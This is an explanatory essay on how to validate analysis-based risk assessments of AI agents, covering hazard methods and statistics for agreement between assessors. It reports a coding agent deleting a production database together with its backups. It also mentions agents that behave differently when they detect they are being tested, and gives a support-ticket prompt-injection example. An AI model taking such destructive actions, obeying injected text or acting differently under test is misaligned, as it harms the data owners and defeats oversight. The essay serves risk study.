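# Validating risk assessments of AI agents that rest on analysis rather than benchmarks

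## What an analysis-based assessment claims and what it means to validate it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. Companies that deploy agents, and the insurers and regulators who deal with the consequences, want to know what harm an agent could do before it does any. Sometimes they can measure the risk they care about with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Often no benchmark measures that risk, so they have to reason about the system, its uses and its safeguards instead. An analysis-based assessment is a risk assessment that rests mainly on such reasoning. The assessor is whoever produces it, whether a person, a team or another AI model. Validating the assessment means checking whether its claims match the facts about the system or what later happens.

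Engineers have used analysis to assess risk since at least the 1960s, when they drew fault trees for the Minuteman missile and the Boeing 747 (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, 2014). But in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) found far less research on whether such analyses are valid than one would expect from their wide use in industry.

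A hypothetical company sells booking software to dental clinics. Its engineers have given a coding agent shell access to a build server, where it picks up tickets, edits code and runs tests. Some tickets concern slow queries, so the agent also has a credential for the test copy of the database. Through an oversight, the same credential gives access to the production database, which holds the clinics' records. An engineer reviews every code change before release, but nobody reviews the agent's shell commands. Backups run nightly to storage that the agent could erase with the same credential.

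A similar incident occurred on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with one API call to the firm's cloud provider. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) that the recent backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, and that access tokens with broad permissions had let the agent reach across environments. Both articles rest largely on the founder's account.

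An event like this, in which an agent's action caused harm, is an incident. A hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the overly broad credential. Definitions of a hazard vary. Rae and colleagues define it as a state that can cause harm without anything else going wrong. The credential alone would hardly qualify, since the agent must still run the wrong command. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses a definition that includes any state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, so the credential probably qualifies. Two careful assessors who agree on all the facts about a system could therefore list different numbers of hazards because they use different definitions.

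### Why a benchmark may not settle the matter

A benchmark of coding skill tells the booking company little about its own risk, which comes from a credential and a backup arrangement specific to that company. Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose the agent would delete live data once in 50,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 98% chance of showing no deletions, yet an agent that handles 24,000 tasks a year would delete live data about once every two years. PRA for AI, a framework for probabilistic risk assessment, treats test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a model can be, though it accepts that benchmarks are largely adequate for risks that anyone can readily reproduce.

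Agents may also behave differently when something in their surroundings reveals that they are being tested. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists such cues among six features that make an agent's risk hard to judge from past records. In its sandbox experiments, predictions of live behaviour were wrong when the prompt told the agent about a safety gate, which is software that stops or refuses risky actions.

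Harm can also occur when no part of a system misbehaves. The booking company might run a second agent that deletes any storage that lacks an owner tag. If the coding agent removes a tag while tidying a configuration file, the second agent deletes the clinics' records, although both agents have done their jobs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a collection of safe agents need not be safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to whole organisations, including their people and policies. Some of the factors that matter there lie outside the model, so no test of the model would reveal them. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and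 colleagues, 2026) examined AI developers' public safety documents and found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict a system.

### What five methods would produce

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst identifies the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps the control structure: who or what commands whom, and what feedback they get. As Mylius sets out, the analyst next checks whether each control action could lead to a hazard if it is missing, present, mistimed or of the wrong duration, then writes loss scenarios that explain how this could happen. At the booking company, the loss is permanent deletion of clinic records. Engineers command the agent, the agent commands the database, and the engineers read the logs the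 next morning. One unsafe control action is a delete command from a session connected to the live database. In the loss scenario, an old configuration file contains the live address, the agent mistakes it for the test copy's address, and a clean-up script finishes deleting the records hours before anyone reads the logs.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. For each part, the analyst lists how it can fail and what would follow. The analyst commonly rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. A backup job that silently writes empty files might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A command filter that misses a delete statement inside a script might score 9 × 6 × 4 = 216. The tie means very little because the ratings are only ranks. FMEA would not list the accident with the owner tag, since no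 part failed. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using FMEA in their own study because it is poorly suited to such interactions.

A threat model starts with the people who might want to cause the harm. For example, anyone who can file a support ticket at the booking company can include an instruction to export the patient table, and the agent may follow it as though it came from an engineer. The analyst records the attacker, the entry point, what is at stake and the safeguards along the route, often with a severity band such as High. These bands depend heavily on judgement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a threat analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, raters fill in 11 metrics from a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities and 10 further factors for each threat, and the band is calculated from these 21 entries.

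A probabilistic risk model splits the path to harm into steps and puts a number on each. Suppose the company's experts estimate that one task in 1,000 leads to a destructive command, that one such command in 50 reaches the live database, and that the backups fail one time in ten. With 24,000 tasks a year:

24,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.048 unrecoverable losses a year,

or about one chance in twenty. The multiplication assumes that a deletion leaves the odds on the backups unchanged. If the command that wipes the data also wipes the backups, the last factor is close to 1, the expected number rises to 0.48, and the chance of at least one such loss in a year is nearly two in five. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to write assumptions like this one down, and to estimate in coarse bands such as orders of magnitude,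 because AI systems lack the failure histories that engineers of older machinery can draw on. Carlucci and colleagues are more sceptical where loss of control over AI is concerned. They see no established way to divide the path into steps and no catastrophic precedent to count, and they consider tests of what models are inclined to do too immature to supply inputs.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The booking company's safety case might open with the claim that the agent will cause no unrecoverable loss of records while it works on tickets. Supporting claims might be that destructive commands are rare, with logs from a trial month as evidence, and that the backups can restore everything up to the previous night, with the report of a restore drill as evidence. The claim about backups is load-bearing, meaning that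 the conclusion changes if that premise fails. The restore drill is incomplete evidence for it, because a drill run while the backups are intact doesn't show whether the agent could erase them.

### Four kinds of claim

These outputs contain four kinds of claim. STPA and threat modelling mainly produce a list of hazards, with the routes from each to harm. FMEA ratings and severity bands are rankings or scores. The probabilistic model produces a probability, and the safety case presents an argument for a conclusion. Real documents mix these kinds of claim. For example, a threat model with severity bands both lists hazards and rates them.

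*Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a common way to write down a risk, as a scenario, its probability and its consequence. A hazard list gives only the scenarios. A severity score adds some information about consequences, and only a probabilistic model is meant to cover all three. A safety case goes further and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aven and colleagues insist that this judgement depends partly on values, so a test can check the premises of a safety case but cannot by itself prove or refute that conclusion.

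| Kind of claim | In the coding-agent case | Test that can check it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | The agent's credential can delete live data | Compare the list with later incidents, or with the list of an independent team | A loose matching rule turns vague entries into hits; unreported incidents never enter the comparison |
| Ranking or severity score | Deletion of live data: High | Have other assessors score the same items; compare the order with harm on record | Assessors may share a mistake; incident records favour harms that are easy to see |
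| Probability | One chance in twenty per year of unrecoverable loss | Score many such forecasts against outcomes | One quiet year fits almost any low number; a fix changes the outcome |
| Argument for a conclusion | Acceptably safe, because backups restore the data | Ask hostile reviewers to break it; test the load-bearing premises directly | Reviewers may lack time or access, and overlook a premise that nobody wrote down |

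Older industries have similar tests. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019), which concerns a method from oil and gas, discusses three: a reality check against past accidents at similar installations, a comparison with a parallel analysis of the same installation, and review by technical experts. (It calls the parallel analysis a "benchmark", but does not mean a set of tasks for an AI model.) The reality check gives evidence on whether analysts can find hazards and causes. It might show, for example, that they foresee component failures well but human error poorly.

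A hazard list can also pass a coverage check that doesn't test it against the world and so can't detect a missing hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) contains an STPA hazard analysis that a language model carried out with software support. Its coverage table shows no gap in the chain from hazards to safety constraints. All 15 hazards have at least one unsafe control action, and all 156 unsafe control actions have a hazard and a safety constraint, though 38 of the 156 constraints cite no verified reference. The chain is complete by construction, as the paper states, because the software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action, then derives a constraint from each slot that applies.

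Rankings are hard to validate against incidents because someone has to decide what the incidents were. OWASP, a community of software security practitioners, publishes an expert ranking of the ten main risks of applications that use language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared the 2026 ranking with a large body of incidents and found only weak agreement, with an interval that includes zero. The project's author alone settled the labels of all 1,200 incidents used as ground truth, overriding the consensus of the AI models on 553 of them. The same person had also written the ranking and reviewed the statistics. The weak agreement could therefore come from a poor ranking or from poor labels, and the study rules out neither.

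How accurate a probability estimate must be depends on the decision it supports. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system with a limit of one dangerous fault per million flight hours and an estimate of 0.8. The estimate supports the decision only if its error stays below 0.2 per million hours. The booking company might tolerate one chance in ten of losing its records in a year. An estimate of one in twenty could then be too low by a factor of two without changing the decision, but the mistake about the backups put the estimate off by a factor of almost eight. Waiting for events would have been a slow way to discover that mistake. As Rae and colleagues point out, forty years without an accident give almost no support to a forecast of one accident in a million years. A plant with one accident in a thousand years would also have about a 96% chance of going forty years without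 one.

Every test has its own blind spot, so Reid and colleagues advise establishing validity gradually, using several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent assessors reach the same result on the same system. Validity is the degree to which an assessment's claims match what is true or what later happens. An assessment can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose the booking company hires five consultants who work independently from the same two-year-old architecture diagram. The diagram shows the backups stored separately and protected by their own credential, so all five rate permanent loss of records as Low. They agree perfectly, but their ratings are wrong because the backups now share the agent's credential.

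Aven and colleagues warn of an "unwarranted consensus" among experts, in which group thinking replaces an honest account of the gaps in what they know. Among the consultants, a common source of information was enough to produce such a consensus without a group. A common origin may have the same effect on AI models used as assessors. Reid and colleagues describe how agents built on similar models can fail together on the same inputs. If that also holds for risk assessment, five copies of one model are closer to one assessor than to five independent ones.

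Disagreement is more informative than agreement. An accurate method must be precise, and a precise method must give similar results whoever uses it, so Rae and colleagues conclude that reliability studies can rebut a claim of accuracy but never confirm it. If the five consultants had given yearly chances of permanent loss ranging from one in ten to one in 100,000, the company would know without waiting for an incident that the method cannot support a decision that depends on the number. One consultant might still be right, but the company would have no way to tell which.

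A difference between two hazard lists is weaker evidence of error, because both can be correct, each having caught hazards the other missed. The company then does best to merge them. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which they say are meant to make the judgements open to audit. That is a fair defence of using the method to find hazards, but it does not justify treating a single list as complete.

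The meaning of validity for a probability is also disputed. Aven and Heide (2009) argue in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* that it depends on how the analyst interprets probability. An analyst who treats a probability as a long-run frequency can ask how close the estimate is to the true value, while one who treats it as a degree of belief can ask whether the number faithfully expresses the assessor's uncertainty. "One in twenty" may do that even if the database disappears that year. A company that compares the number with a limit needs it to be roughly accurate, so faithfully expressing the assessor's uncertainty is not enough.

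### Usefulness and the prevented event

An inaccurate assessment can still be useful. The booking company's estimate of one in twenty was badly off, but an engineer who had to justify the figure for the backups might well have looked up which credential opens them. Rae and colleagues distinguish the claim that a risk estimate is accurate from the claim that making it improves safety. They believe that quantitative analysis, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but they admit that they cannot show this. Some evidence of usefulness comes from Google, where two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months and identified several defects. Mylius quotes Google's account that finding these defects at the outset would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made this judgement after the incidents had happened and without a comparison group.

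Useful assessments can also be harder to validate, because companies that act on a warning may prevent the incident it predicted. Suppose an assessor warns in January that an agent will probably delete live data within the year. In February the company gives the agent a credential that opens only the test copy, and no deletion happens that year. Scored against the incident record, the forecast will count as a false alarm, although the assessor may have been right. A company that ignored the same warning and got lucky will have an identical record. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. Had an earlier assessment prompted the separation, there might have been no incident to cite. Comparisons with incident catalogues are distorted in the same way, since hazards that assessors identified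 and companies then fixed tend to drop out of the catalogues, while overlooked hazards remain.

A partial remedy is to make the forecast conditional, stating the chance of a deletion if the credential stays as it is. After February the condition no longer holds, so the forecast is excluded from the scoring instead of counting as a miss. This is fair to the assessor but leaves the forecast untested, and the excluded forecasts will often be the ones that persuaded someone to act.

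Records of blocked attempts can recover some of the lost evidence if they are detailed enough. Zhao and colleagues give a toy example of a run with four actions, in which a monitor scores the third as so risky that a new gate would end the run there. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, nobody can tell whether it happened before the stop or after it, and the gate would have prevented only harm that came after. In their experiments, the harm ceiling they could certify for a stopping gate was up to 2.5 times higher without that detail. They also restored sandboxes to the point where a gate would have intervened and let the agent continue, which settled two decisions that the log alone had left open. The booking company could similarly restore a disposable copy of its old setup, including the broad credential, at the point of each refused delete command and see how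 often the copy loses its records.

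## How far independent assessors agree

A company can measure the reliability of its risk assessments by giving the same system to several assessors and comparing their results. For its coding agent, the booking company could freeze a description of the system on a set date: the access policies, the architecture diagram, the backup settings and a month of shell logs. Every assessor would work alone, with the same files and the same rubric defining High, Medium and Low. The company would calculate the agreement between their answers before anyone discussed them.

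Each condition rules out another possible explanation for the result. If the system changes between two assessments, differences caused by the change look like differences in judgement. If the assessors talk, a confident colleague can sway the others, and their agreement is then weak evidence of what a separate team would have concluded. A discussion afterwards is still useful because it shows which differences came from a misread log and which came from different views of the danger.

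Freezing the description means that every assessor inherits its errors. The company could instead let each assessor interview the engineers and inspect the servers. That would test more of the assessment process, but the company could no longer tell whether two assessors disagreed because they had seen different evidence or because they had judged the same evidence differently.

### Measuring agreement on ratings

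Suppose two assessors rate 50 hazards as High or not High. Both rate 2 hazards High and 44 not High. They disagree on the other 4, and each assessor rates 2 of those High. They agree on 46 of the 50 hazards, a rate of 0.92.

That figure looks better than it is, because High ratings are rare. Each assessor used the rating only 4 times in 50. Two people who each assigned four High ratings at random would still agree on about 85% of the hazards. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

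kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed agreement. C is the agreement expected if each assessor kept their own share of High ratings but assigned them at random. Here C = 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853, so kappa = 0.067 / 0.147 = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form with a different chance term:

AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G), with G = 2h(1 − h)

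The letter h stands for the average share of High ratings, which is 0.08 in this case. G is 0.147, so AC1 = 0.773 / 0.853 = 0.91. (With more than two categories, C is the sum, over the categories, of one assessor's share times the other's. G is the sum of h(1 − h) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.)

The same ratings therefore give 0.46 with Cohen's coefficient and 0.91 with Gwet's. The two differ in how they estimate chance agreement when nearly all ratings fall into one category. Cohen's estimate rises towards 1, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Gwet's falls towards 0, because Gwet assumes that assessors guess only on hard cases and that most cases in a dominant category are easy. If both assessors had rated 23 hazards High and another 23 not High, and had disagreed on 4, both coefficients would be 0.84.

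The better choice depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know how often a second assessor would change a rating, 0.91 is a fair summary. If it will spend money only on High hazards, it should look at the six hazards that at least one assessor rated High, because the assessors agreed on only two of them. Kappa is also unstable when a category is rare. If the assessors had agreed on High for one of the four disputed hazards, kappa would have been 0.63. Anyone who reports a coefficient should therefore also report the counts.

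Many rubrics have more than two levels, and assessors who choose High and Medium disagree less than assessors who choose High and Low. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted form of AC1, count smaller disagreements as partial agreement. On a four-level scale, a difference of one level counts as two thirds of an agreement with linear weights and eight ninths with quadratic weights.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and reassigned at random. It works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings, so it suits studies in which assessors rate different subsets of the items. A negative alpha means that the assessors disagree more than expected under random reassignment.

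The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the rated items rather than from the assessors or from error. In its usual form, it drops if one assessor is consistently stricter, even when both rank the items in the same order. It also drops when the items are similar, because there is then little real variation to detect.

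### Severity and control scores

A small test with published scores shows how much the choice of statistic matters. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method in which a person scores security controls from 0 to 3, and software then calculates how feasible each known type of attack is. To check the person's scoring, a second assessor independently scored 15 controls on each of two projects, KServe and vLLM, which are software for running AI models, not agents. Both assessors used the same frozen version of each project's code and the same list of files that could count as evidence.

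They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one level in 11 more. Because Huang and colleagues print both sets of scores, it is possible to add AC2 to their own figures:

| Statistic | Credit for a one-level difference | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | None | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | None | 0.41 |
| Cohen's kappa, linear weights | Two thirds | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | Eight ninths | 0.73 |
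| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | Eight ninths | 0.84 |

The assessors gave different scores in two cases out of five, but a reader who saw only the last row would think they had nearly agreed.

Huang and colleagues expect these differences to have little effect on the final results, since nearly all are within one level, but their own rules give some reason for doubt. If any control that a defence requires scores zero, the defence has a strength of zero, and an attack type gets the highest feasibility level if any of its core defences has a strength of zero. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a zero and the other did not. A one-level difference of that kind can move an attack type to the highest level. Running the software once with each assessor's scores would show how many attack types change level.

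Once a person has entered the scores, the software is entirely predictable. A solver searched for violations of 302 logical requirements, such as the rule that a stronger control must never raise the assessed feasibility, and found none. But the two assessors sometimes entered different scores, such as 0 and 2 for KServe's vulnerability scanning. These disagreements clustered where a project's documentation described a security practice but no file in the repository showed that anything enforced it.

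The payments study *Beyond the Mandate* includes a larger test, and this one does concern AI agents. Its severity score, AIVSS, is calculated from 11 vulnerability metrics and 10 agent-related factors. One person scored all 48 threats in the study's catalogue. Eight outside assessors, four from academia and four from industry, then scored 25 of them. After two practice examples, each assessor independently scored five threats given to everyone and one of two batches of ten, which made 120 ratings in all.

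Pairs of assessors assigned the same band 92.3% of the time, almost the same raw agreement as in the example of the 50 hazards. With quadratic weights, AC2 was 0.984 and alpha was 0.802 (95% confidence interval 0.520 to 0.978). The outside assessors reproduced the original band in 111 of the 120 ratings. The researchers had set a target of 0.61 for the lower end of AC2's interval, and the result easily met it. They acknowledge that this target comes from a convention for kappa that nobody has validated for weighted AC2.

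The result is good evidence that people who follow this rubric arrive at the same band, but weaker evidence that they judge the threats the same way. Medium covers every score from 4.0 to 6.9, so assessors can differ on several of the 21 entries without leaving the band. For example, a replay attack, in which someone reuses a signed payment authorisation, scores 6.3 in the simplest architecture. An assessor would have to raise the agent-related factors by three half-point steps before the threat became High. The researchers had also chosen the threats and fixed the architecture for each, so the test covered only scoring and doesn't show whether eight people would have found the same threats.

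The 11 vulnerability metrics come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Under its specification, scores should not depend on who assigns them. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this for version 3.1 with 196 CVSS users. Each person scored a few common vulnerabilities, and the study compared their answers on each metric.

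Assessors rated three metrics inconsistently: where an attacker must be to reach the flaw, whether a victim has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. They disagreed on widespread types of vulnerability, including the top two on a well-known 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses. The properties of the metrics mattered more than the assessors' experience or their knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of them had never read. In a preliminary survey of 18 experienced users, 8 named the third metric, called Scope, as hard to judge.

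Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again. The severity changed for 68% of these participants, each of whom had scored several vulnerabilities. If changing one rating out of four was enough to be counted, a one-in-four chance of changing any single rating would produce about the same figure. Even that rate is high for a system that people use to set priorities. Inconsistency in each assessor's ratings over time also limits how well assessors can agree with each other.

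The payments study and the CVSS study are compatible. Wunder and colleagues found disagreement on individual metrics, whereas the payments study measured agreement on wide bands that combine many entries. Version 4.0 of CVSS, which AIVSS uses, has also replaced Scope with separate ratings for the effects on other systems. But the eight assessors scored each threat only once, so nobody knows how many of their bands would be the same if they scored the threats again nine months later.

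### Hazard lists

Kappa can't be calculated for two hazard lists because it requires the number of hazards that neither team listed, which is unknown. The simplest alternative is the overlap, which is the share of all the listed hazards that appear on both lists. Suppose one team lists 30 hazards for the booking company's agent and another lists 24, with 12 on both lists. That makes 42 different hazards, so the overlap is 12/42, or 29%.

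The overlap can also yield an estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark a first catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it found 40% of all hazards, then its 24 hazards are 40% of the total. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

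total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The teams have named 42, so about 18 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that a hazard on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. A shared template breaks this assumption. Suppose the system really has 60 hazards, the template prompts the teams for 40 of them, and neither team looks any further. The teams again list 30 and 24, which is 75% and 60% of the hazards in the template. If they choose independently among those 40, they will have about 18 in common. The estimate becomes 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the teams have named 36 hazards, so only 4 seem to be missing. The true number is 24, because the 20 hazards outside the template are also missing and the estimate doesn't count them.

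Two runs of one AI model can miss the same hazards, because both will list the hazards the model readily suggests and omit those it never suggests. Human teams have a milder version of this problem even without a template, since some hazards are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard for everyone. Such overlap makes the estimate too low.

Other errors raise the estimate. If whoever compares the lists misses three matches because the teams worded them differently, the shared count falls from 12 to 9 and the estimated total rises from 60 to 80. The estimate also rises when teams deliberately look in different places, because they then share fewer hazards. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If it is high and the matching is sound, the teams have probably missed many hazards. A low estimate offers little reassurance unless the teams used different methods and sources.

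*Beyond the Mandate* compares its catalogue of 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to identify threats from a system's components and data flows. The researchers had built the catalogue with MAESTRO, a framework centred on agents and their interactions. They then ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of five deployment architectures, which produced 124 threat scenarios. They used another language model to identify which threats in the catalogue these scenarios covered, and checked every match it proposed.

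The scenarios fully covered 19 of the 48 threats and partly covered 13 more, or two thirds in total. A partial match had to include the core failure and its effect but could miss details specific to the payment protocol. The tool matched 8 of the 9 threats in which someone gains false authority, but only 3 of the 7 in which records fail to show who was responsible. Two outside annotators examined the 16 unmatched threats and, after settling one disagreement, judged all 16 valid and distinct. A company relying on this tool alone would apparently have missed a third of the catalogue. The true share could be lower, because the researchers did not recheck the cases in which the judging model had found no match.

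All 124 of the tool's scenarios matched something in the catalogue, so the tool added no new threats. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would then give a total of 48 threats, with none missed by both methods, which is hard to believe for a protocol that had no complete public deployment at the time. Both methods started from the same description of the protocol's life cycle and security properties, so a threat missing from that description would have been hard to find with either. The researchers warn that this shared starting point may have raised the agreement. They also judged whether each scenario fitted their own catalogue.

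### Probabilities

The widest disagreements appear when assessors have to produce numbers. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant in a project called ASSURANCE. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for trucks. According to the EU's research database CORDIS, the project aimed to have the teams carry out their case studies independently and then to explain the discrepancies.

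*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven teams' risk analyses of the same chemical site. The teams received the same documents, had one opportunity to visit the site and shared the answers to their questions. Each team first identified hazards using its own mix of methods. Their selections differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. This is encouraging, although the comparison could not have revealed an important event that all seven teams missed. The teams also used words such as "catastrophic" and "likely" in different senses.

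The teams then met, compared their findings and agreed on a set of common scenarios. Six of them estimated how often each of these events would occur. Even with this shared list, the estimates were far apart:

| Event | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection between a truck and its unloading arm fails | 0.00000015 | 0.0037 | about 25,000 |
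| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.00000002 | 0.0004 | 20,000 |
| Connection between a ship and its unloading arm fails | 0.0000041 | 0.0058 | about 1,400 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 0.0000000015 | 0.00000023 | about 150 |
| A 4-inch pipe breaks | 0.000059 | 0.00073 | about 12 |

The teams' estimates for the truck connection range from one failure in about 270 years to one in more than six million years, so no decision about the plant could be based on a single team's figure.

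The teams often differed for mundane reasons. For the 10-inch pipe, they counted lengths from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year, while another assumed 20 hours a year. Together, these two choices can change an estimate by a factor of nearly 40,000. Yet the teams' listed rates of mechanical failure per metre for this pipe were within a factor of two of each other, so most of the gap could arise without any real disagreement about how reliable pipes are. For other events, the teams used different databases or included different failure causes.

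The choice of method can also change the result, even when the plant and the failure data stay the same. In *Différences entre approches semi-quantitative et quantitative pour l'évaluation probabiliste des risques technologiques* (2015), Rosner, Brissaud and colleagues analysed one gas separator in two ways. The faster method assumes each safety barrier reduces the risk by a round factor such as 10 or 100. The slower one calculates the reduction from failure rates and test intervals. The results differed by up to a factor of ten.

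A company that hires one assessor sees only that assessor's margin of error, which may understate how much assessors differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the error ranges that teams gave for their own estimates were much narrower than the differences between the teams.

The teams agreed more on the order of the events than on their frequencies. All six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last. Lauridsen and colleagues describe near-unanimity at the top as well, but only four of the six ranked the ship's unloading connection first. One reason for the closer agreement on order is that a team's habits push many of its estimates in the same direction, which changes the numbers much more than the ranking. One team, for example, gave the highest estimate for nine of the eleven common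 events.

Agreement on the events' ranking also depended on a shared approach. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each event to happen, rather than estimating its frequency. By this count, a truck's tank rupturing was among the most likely events and the ship's connection failing was among the least likely, which nearly reverses the other teams' ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues consider the count insufficient unless someone also judges how good each safeguard is.

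The analysts in ASSURANCE could look up failure rates for pipes and tanks. Assessors of AI agents have no comparable tables, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, so there is little reason to expect their estimates to agree more closely. The booking company's estimate is the product of three uncertain factors. If two assessors differ by a factor of ten on each, in the same direction, their results differ by a factor of a thousand.

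### Disagreement about principles

Better data and clearer definitions would have brought the ammonia estimates closer together, but some disagreements would remain even then because assessors deliberately apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written responses to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists scored each response on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, using five-point scales with written descriptions of each level. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

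The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the correlation to 0.525, which is still only fair on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on ADHD.

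The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Alpha was −0.203, which means they disagreed more than they would have if their ratings had been shuffled at random. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first had given 163 of those a 2, a pattern too regular to come from carelessness.

The interviews explain the disagreement. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are defensible. The explanation is convincing because the scores for this factor closely follow the stated rules. Interviews alone would be weak evidence of a difference in principle, since people can invent reasons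 for their scores afterwards. With only three psychiatrists, it is harder to tell whether disagreements on the other factors reflect principle or temperament.

Averaging doesn't resolve such a dispute. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and the other a 2, the average is 3, a score that neither would defend. With more assessors, the average would merely reflect how many of them held each view.

Risk assessors can agree on how likely a harm is and still rate it differently. Suppose two assessors accept that a booking company's AI agent has a one in twenty chance of destroying clinics' records within a year. One might rate this High because the loss would be permanent, while the other rates it Medium because it probably won't happen. Training the assessors further won't settle this. The company has to decide which standard it wants and write it into the rubric.

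In the same study, the psychiatrists' scores for the likelihood and the severity of harm had a correlation of 0.914, apparently because both scores reflected one overall impression of danger. If assessors of agents do the same, a rubric that scores likelihood and severity separately and then multiplies them counts that impression twice.

### How to raise agreement, and why validity may not follow

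The disagreements in these studies suggest two remedies. The first is an anchored rubric, which ties each level to something an assessor can observe. Murphy and Matthews (2026) propose replacing general guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*. For example, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested a system for bias and how often bias incidents have occurred before, rather than estimate how likely the system is to cause one. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest linking more of their scores to specific files, especially where a control could be a stated intention or an enforced rule.

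The other remedy is for assessors to work from a shared model of the system. If the ammonia teams had used one agreed table of pipe lengths and hours of use, they would have disagreed much less. For an AI agent, such a model would list every credential, what each one gives access to, which commands the agent can run, and who reviews those commands.

Both remedies remove differences between assessors, but neither ensures that the answer they agree on is right. An anchor replaces a difficult judgement with something easier to observe, and the observation may not match what the assessor was meant to judge. Huang and colleagues score a control as zero when the listed files contain no evidence of it, so two assessors can follow the rule correctly and both be wrong about a project that keeps its incident plan elsewhere. The rule is deliberately cautious, but it measures what the repository shows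 rather than which controls the project has. Only 15 of the 62 controls in the full method were suitable for a test based on public repositories.

An anchored rubric can also leave out the fact that matters. Murphy and Matthews's example factors for security include the system's level of autonomy and the frequency of past security incidents. Two assessors of the booking company's agent could give identical answers on both without noticing that its credential opens the backups. An outdated shared model can mislead every assessor at once, as the old architecture diagram misled the five consultants.

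Coarser scales also raise agreement, but they record less information. If the booking company merged Medium and High, disagreements between those two levels would no longer appear in the statistics, but the company could no longer use the ratings to decide which of those hazards to fix first.

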